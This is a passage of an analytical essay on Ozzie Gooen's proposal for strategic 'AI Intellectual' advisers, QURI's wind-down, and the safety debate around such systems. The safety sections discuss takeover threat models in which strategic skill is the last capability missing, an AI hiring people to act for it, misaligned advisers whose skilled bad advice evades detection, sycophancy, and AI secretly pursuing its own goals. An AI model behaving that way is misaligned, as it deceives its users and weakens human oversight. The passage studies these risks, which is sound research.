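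This is awkward for Gooen's case, because the customer was wealthy and sympathetic, and public information and careful method still weren't enough. The leadership also had better uses for the team's people, a problem that an AI system would at least avoid. Gooen took the closure as some evidence that ambitious work of this kind had become more limited, and he still considers the area "under-investigated". In his comments on the original post, he admits that the rationality community probably overrates the importance of rationality.

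### How neglected the work was

The post's reception is weak evidence that few people were interested. It got 37 points on the EA Forum, close to the median of 34 for 20 of Gooen's posts there between June 2024 and June 2026. The only discussion there was one exchange between Sanjay and Gooen. The announcements of Squiggle AI and RoastMyPost got 90 and 116 points, so readers seem to have preferred tools they could try to an argument for building more of them. On LessWrong, the post had 18 points by April 2025, compared with 92 for Squiggle AI, but its 11 comments made for a livelier discussion than on the EA Forum.

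The LessWrong reader stopped at the summary because of a "huge prior", a strong starting assumption, that text which sounds so edited by a language model is almost always low quality. Gooen replied that he had disclosed the editing in the introduction and put only some key parts back into his own voice. He thought the editing had made the post more readable overall. He later wrote that he was "obviously disappointed by the little attention here / downvotes" and couldn't tell whether people disagreed with him or thought the post was badly written.

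The scores can't settle that, and they don't count anyone who was building such a system without discussing it on a forum. Silence is also poor evidence for Gooen's suspicion that people had reasons other than the ones they gave. The comment about machine-sounding text does illustrate one obstacle to trust. Skipping such text is a sensible way for busy readers to save time, but they will also miss good analysis that sounds like AI.

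Money and staff are a better measure of neglect, and the field gained some of both after the post. The Future of Life Foundation ran a fellowship from July to October 2025 in which 30 people built AI tools for human reasoning, on stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. (These figures come from Longterm Wiki, an AI-written site, so they may be wrong.) In December 2025 Coefficient Giving announced that it was seeking projects that use AI to improve forecasting and support sound decisions. Its call for programmes and events, which a University of Washington research centre reposted as CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), included "AI for epistemics".

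But Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, eleven days after that notice appeared. The fund had given out $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on Marcus's post, and key forecasting grants now come from the funder's other programmes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported QURI, announced its closure in August. Its successor started with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds Is Launching the Transformative AI Fund*. By 2026 the wider field was less neglected, but its funding was unstable and most of the visible work was on forecasting and tools, with much less on general strategic judgment.

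### What became of Gooen's project

Gooen moved closer to his original idea in 2026. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*, a profile page for a project it supported, gives his topic as using language models to evaluate "longtermist" strategy documents, which concern humanity's long-term future. His main project was LongtermWiki, a reference site on the organisations, debates and track records in AI safety. The site's *About This Wiki* page describes it as a tool to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. This is close to Gooen's sample question about how to divide resources to do the most good.

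Claude wrote the whole site. A basic page cost about $3 to $6 and a better one $10 to $30, near the bottom of the range Gooen had imagined for an essay by an AI Intellectual. Claude also supplied many percentages and grades, and Gooen warned that any without a citation might well be guesses. The entry on the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship, for example, has a score of 45 for importance but none for tractability or neglectedness. The site could organise what people already knew, but nobody had shown that its judgments were good enough to guide funding.

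On 19 June 2026 Gooen announced that QURI would stop new development and that he would start work on AI safety at Google DeepMind the following week. He wrote in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he had felt "particularly constrained by compute budgets" and more worried about short timelines, and that the DeepMind job had a higher expected value. QURI had consisted mainly of Gooen for the last year. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost would keep running, with funding for at least four years of basic maintenance. The announcement doesn't mention LongtermWiki.

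His reasons affect how a small group could pursue the idea, but they don't show that the idea was wrong. An AI Intellectual would cost far more to run than Squiggle AI, and a nonprofit with one full-time employee can't easily pay for that at scale.

Raising money had been hard too. Dawn Drescher, who was interested in taking over QURI, asked whether about $1 million over two years was realistic. Gooen answered that fundraising had been "definitely not trivial" even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than that, one year at a time. He said most funders in effective altruism were now focusing on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. He thought money from Anthropic might change this but hadn't seen it happen yet.

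Drescher also asked why Gooen hadn't turned the tools into a business. Gooen said the market was small and he cared more about helping altruistic researchers than selling to companies. He also wasn't sure Squiggle still offered a large company enough, now that language models were so much more powerful. The same doubt applies to other software built around a model, since the next model may do the job without it.

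## Whether strategic AI advisers would be dangerous

To call this work relatively safe, Gooen has to show that making AI better at strategy wouldn't also make it more dangerous. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, he compares AI advisers with today's human advisers, an easier standard to meet than perfect safety.

### From 2x to 100x

Many people already take their strategic views from intellectuals who have serious limitations and biases. Gooen believes AI systems will soon beat these intellectuals on tests of ability and benevolence, which includes honesty and transparency. This is the basis for his "2x AI intellectual", which would be twice as effective as the top humans and safer. People who switched to it would be "in a strictly better position", because they already defer to somebody and would now have a better source. The system should also be at least as good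 as human experts at spotting dangers in later AI.

Gooen doesn't extend this to much stronger systems. He thinks a "100x AI intellectual" might not be safe, especially if developers reached it quickly. He suggests they build the 2x system first and use its advice to decide what to do next. He adds that people may not have much choice, because a world that AI has radically changed may need better judgment than humans can supply.

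Gooen also doubts that a 2x system would set off runaway progress. It might be excellent at choosing directions for AI safety research, he writes, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to do the technical work. This reassurance is weaker now, because the AI agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested did technical safety research themselves. A developer could give an adviser's plan to agents like those.

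"Strictly better" is a strong claim because it means better in some respect and worse in none. It also assumes that somebody has already shown the adviser to be reliable, which Gooen acknowledges by making the plan conditional on people being "fairly confident" that the system is more reliable than the human alternatives. But the available tests are weakest on long-range strategy, which includes the question of whether to build the next system.

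Going from 2x to 100x takes about six doublings. Suppose developers ask each system whether the next doubling is safe, and each has a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer that nobody catches. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Gooen's point is that human experts might do worse, but an adviser can be better than they are and still not be safe enough. An adviser may also miss a blind spot that its successor shares, and then the later checks add little.

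### Errors that everyone shares

The other weakness of the "strictly better" claim is that it covers only one user at a time. Suppose ten grantmakers follow ten different intellectuals, who are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all ten are wrong about the same yes-or-no question is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the grantmakers all switch to one AI adviser that is wrong only 15% of the time, each does better on average, but the chance that all ten are wrong together rises to 15%, which is a problem wherever society depends on somebody noticing a mistake.

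The same numbers favour the AI adviser when a single reckless person could do the damage. The chance that at least one of the ten is wrong falls from 97% to 15%. (Human intellectuals read one another, so their errors aren't really independent and both contrasts are too sharp.)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how far AI errors overlap. When agents running on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. N forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten of these agents are worth about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

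Even people who used advisers from different companies would encounter shared biases. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had seven leading models choose between opposed business strategies, such as offering a distinctive product or being the cheapest. Almost all the models strongly favoured distinctive products over low prices, using AI to help workers over using it to replace them, and the long term over the short term. These questions are similar to Gooen's question about Microsoft.

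A consistent preference could be right. Long-term plans may usually be better, and the experiment couldn't show which choice would have succeeded. The models' advice also depended little on the company, which is stronger evidence against them. In over 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, details about the client, such as whether it was a technology startup or a traditional construction firm, shifted the share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average. For five of the seven choices, reversing the order of the two options cut that share by 19%. An AI Intellectual with a long research process might do better, but it would have to overcome this tendency in the underlying model.

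One shared bias, in favor of AI itself, is especially relevant to AI safety. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. Nobody knows how often AI should appear, so they also tested salary estimates. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' estimate by about 10%, although real salaries for the matched jobs differed by less than 3%. An adviser with this bias might also understate AI's risks, but Trabelsi and colleagues didn't test that.

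### Advice that flatters the user

An adviser can also mislead each user in a different direction by supporting whatever that user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how much harm this does. The 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

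In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further the way they already leaned. On questions with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot apparently raised enough points people hadn't considered to outweigh its flattery. When the experimenters made it more sycophantic, this benefit shrank, and choices were about as polarised as with no chatbot.

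This is good evidence for Gooen, because it means a visibly biased adviser can still improve decisions. But the alternative in the experiment was no advice, while Gooen claims that AI will beat the best human advice. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also reviews findings that sycophancy harms users' social judgments and that users rarely notice it, which leaves them unable to make allowances for it.

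### Strategy as the last missing piece

These dangers all come from bad advice, but an AI that is good at strategy could also be dangerous. On LessWrong, a commenter saw "some risk that strategic abilities will be the last step" before AI is powerful enough to take over the world. If so, work on AI Intellectuals could make that happen sooner. The commenter proposed more passive systems that would replace academia as the leading judges of what is true, but would not do strategy.

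Gooen replied that others had raised similar worries, and pointed to benwr's earlier post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*. Benwr argues that AI can't threaten humanity's existence until agents reach the human level at strategic action, and that it probably will soon afterwards. Such an agent could be a threat even if it were bad at many things, because it could pay or persuade people to do them. Benwr's example is an AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube but can hire someone who can. Once agents reach that level, humans would need to give them compatible goals or accurately measure and limit their abilities. Benwr is especially afraid of projects to build "CEO-bots, general-bots, and president-bots", and Gooen wants to automate the work of executives and political strategists, among others.

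Gooen tried to state the underlying view precisely and called it "Strategic Determinism". In his version:

1. Strategic thinking is the main bottleneck in AI progress.
2. Nobody knows when, or whether, AI developers will solve it.
3. Human choices could make that happen much sooner or much later.
4. Soon after it happens, humanity's fate is more or less settled.
5. The solution greatly increases AI capabilities, mainly because AI can then improve itself. A firm that has it alone would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

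This is Gooen's reconstruction, and neither the commenter nor benwr had made all five claims. Gooen finds the view "too clean". He expects AI to get better at different parts of strategy at different times, with limited benefits from each. Building a large program depends more on narrow skills, such as tracking a lot of context, than on strategy. Developers can train many of the strategic skills it needs without a separate strategist. He also expects "idiot savants" that earn a lot of money from coding or finance while reasoning badly about much else.

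Gooen guesses that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year, which bears directly on the fifth claim. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% gain in the firm's effectiveness lets it make its strategist 1% better. The first 5% gain then leads to another of 2.5%, then 1.25%, and the total levels off at about 10%. Self-improvement would run away only if each round produced at least as large a gain as the one before. At Gooen's ratio, each gain is half the previous one, but the ratio is only a guess, and the disagreement depends on it.

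Events since then have favoured Gooen on the first claim. AI improved enormously at coding and mathematics while its strategic judgment lagged, so strategy can't have been the main bottleneck for that progress. But the same evidence makes the commenter's worry more serious, because the fewer other abilities AI lacks, the more likely it is that strategy is the last one missing.

### Reasoning, resources and restrictions

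When Gooen raised the case of a small agent on his laptop, benwr answered that the danger comes from acting with resources, not from reasoning alone. benwr argued that a brilliant AI system shut inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power. Gooen said he was still somewhat confused, because even the most capable groups of humans aren't that powerful without resources. He granted that a system with better strategy than humans and, say, $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

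By the end, the two agreed on most of this. But an adviser with no budget of its own may have users with large budgets, and it affects how they spend them.

Another reader asked benwr whether humans could stay ahead by using AI to improve their own strategy. This is close to Gooen's hope that AI Intellectuals will be one of our best defences. Benwr thought it possible in principle but didn't count on it, because AI agents could use most of the same improvements, except for changes to humans themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces. A strategy adviser that a government can use as software may also be available to a hostile AI agent.

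Gooen's safeguards are mostly limits on the adviser, which would be slow, expensive and restricted to being a tool. If systems became seriously powerful, developers could slow down, test them more and put them under stricter controls. These measures make it harder for the adviser to cause harm directly, but they do much less to stop somebody from copying the method into an agent. A high price is also a weak barrier once the method works, because competitors have a reason to make it cheaper. Gooen's idea of not publicising the work widely could slow copying, but it would also leave fewer outsiders to find the adviser's faults.

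### Advisers that might recommend a pause

Two proposals from 2026, neither a reply to Gooen, treat making AI better at strategy as a way to prevent disaster. In February, Wei Dai suggested in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that AI systems with good enough strategic judgment might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, is too dangerous. They might then persuade or help humans to pause it. Wei Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but thought strategy might be easier because the goal is clearer and it builds on simpler kinds of strategy that developers already know how to train.

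The plan suits people who trust AI of roughly human ability but fear what comes after it. Wei Dai warns that if those earlier systems are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what humans want, better strategy would help them take over. Gooen's plan also depends on those systems being aligned. A misaligned 2x adviser would be a very bad source of advice about whether to build a 4x one, and greater skill would make its bad advice harder to detect.

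One commenter pointed out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world to stop it. If the obstacle is coordination, another adviser who agrees with them may not help much. A more hopeful reply was that a reasonably impartial system might find a cooperative strategy it could recommend to everybody.

Ben Goldhaber, in the other 2026 proposal, describes good AI reasoning as a possible "offramp" from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. He imagines AI systems that analyse policy, recognise such an explosion as a likely outcome and advise decision-makers to avoid it. He gives three ways this could fail:

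- Developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models might express about AI development.
- The models may tell users what they want to hear, when they should behave more like a doctor, who looks after a patient's health even when the patient would prefer other advice.
- Different groups may listen to different models, so that the cautious ones stop while others race ahead.

The first of these is a conflict of interest that Gooen's comparison with human intellectuals misses. A company that sells AI would be training the adviser that people consult about whether the company should build more AI. Gooen wants conflicts of interest to be fully visible, but visibility doesn't remove them. For the third, Goldhaber proposes building institutions and shared systems, such as structured debate, that different models and users can rely on. He expects strategic ability to improve along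 with AI in general, but expects shared trust to require deliberate work.

### The comparison with engineers

Gooen responds to the fear of losing control by noting that people already leave the electrical engineering in their computers to experts. He says they have perhaps lost control "in some technical sense", but the arrangement has worked extremely well. He thinks future generations might find the details of government as boring as the inside of a refrigerator.

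With a refrigerator, everyone agrees on the goal, the owner soon notices if the food is warm, and another manufacturer will sell a replacement. Some government work is similar, such as keeping the water clean. But people disagree about how much economic growth to give up for greater equality, and engineering expertise can't settle that. The results of a constitutional reform may take decades to appear, and nobody can rerun those decades under the old constitution for comparison. Wei Dai similarly argues that high-level strategy gets little or no "feedback from reality".

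The comparison therefore works best when people have already decided what they want and can see whether they are getting it. Gooen says the key question is whether delegation has served our interests, and he wants careful study of specific failures, such as overconfidence in AI or AI that secretly pursues its own goals. But someone who has handed all strategic judgment to an adviser would probably have to rely on the adviser to answer that question, and a bad adviser would say that delegation had served them well.

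### Convergence or lock-in

Gooen expects that as AI gets better at making and explaining strategic choices, those choices will become "increasingly straightforward and convergent". Less than three weeks later, he published *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a much darker story in which the AI systems people rely on keep their users' existing beliefs in place indefinitely. He labels it speculative fiction and calls it "one potential future".

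In the story's 2028, supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement use a reasoning system called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and management consultancies sell their own polished systems. Some academics and hedge funds use DR-BAYSIAN, which is the most accurate but slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. The systems bet against one another on their users' behalf, and at first DR-BAYSIAN wins. The others then start matching its forecasts on precise, near-term facts. On everything else, they develop worldviews that are hard to test or in which the bets don't matter. They compete for people who haven't yet chosen a side, who are easier to persuade, until most people with significant resources are permanently attached to a system.

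The two pieces are partly compatible, because the systems converge on facts that events will soon settle. But most large strategic choices depend on beliefs about other matters, and those drift further apart. The story also undercuts Gooen's assumption that trust will roughly follow trustworthiness, because evaluations show DR-BAYSIAN to be the most accurate and hardly anyone cares. He assumes throughout that humanity broadly gets AI alignment right, so nothing in the story depends on AI systems disobeying their users, who get the advisers they chose.

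The evidence so far gives only limited support to this story. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less and thought it less useful. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than others did. But the story depends on people choosing a chatbot that shares their politics, which none of the participants could do.

There is also some evidence of a different kind of lock-in, in which everyone's beliefs become more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result. Data on real use of OpenAI's GPT models showed sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. The seven models that Romasanta and colleagues tested also mostly agreed with one another, whichever company made them. Gooen expects AI advice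 to converge because the right answers will become obvious, but models that learn from much the same text could converge on wrong answers.
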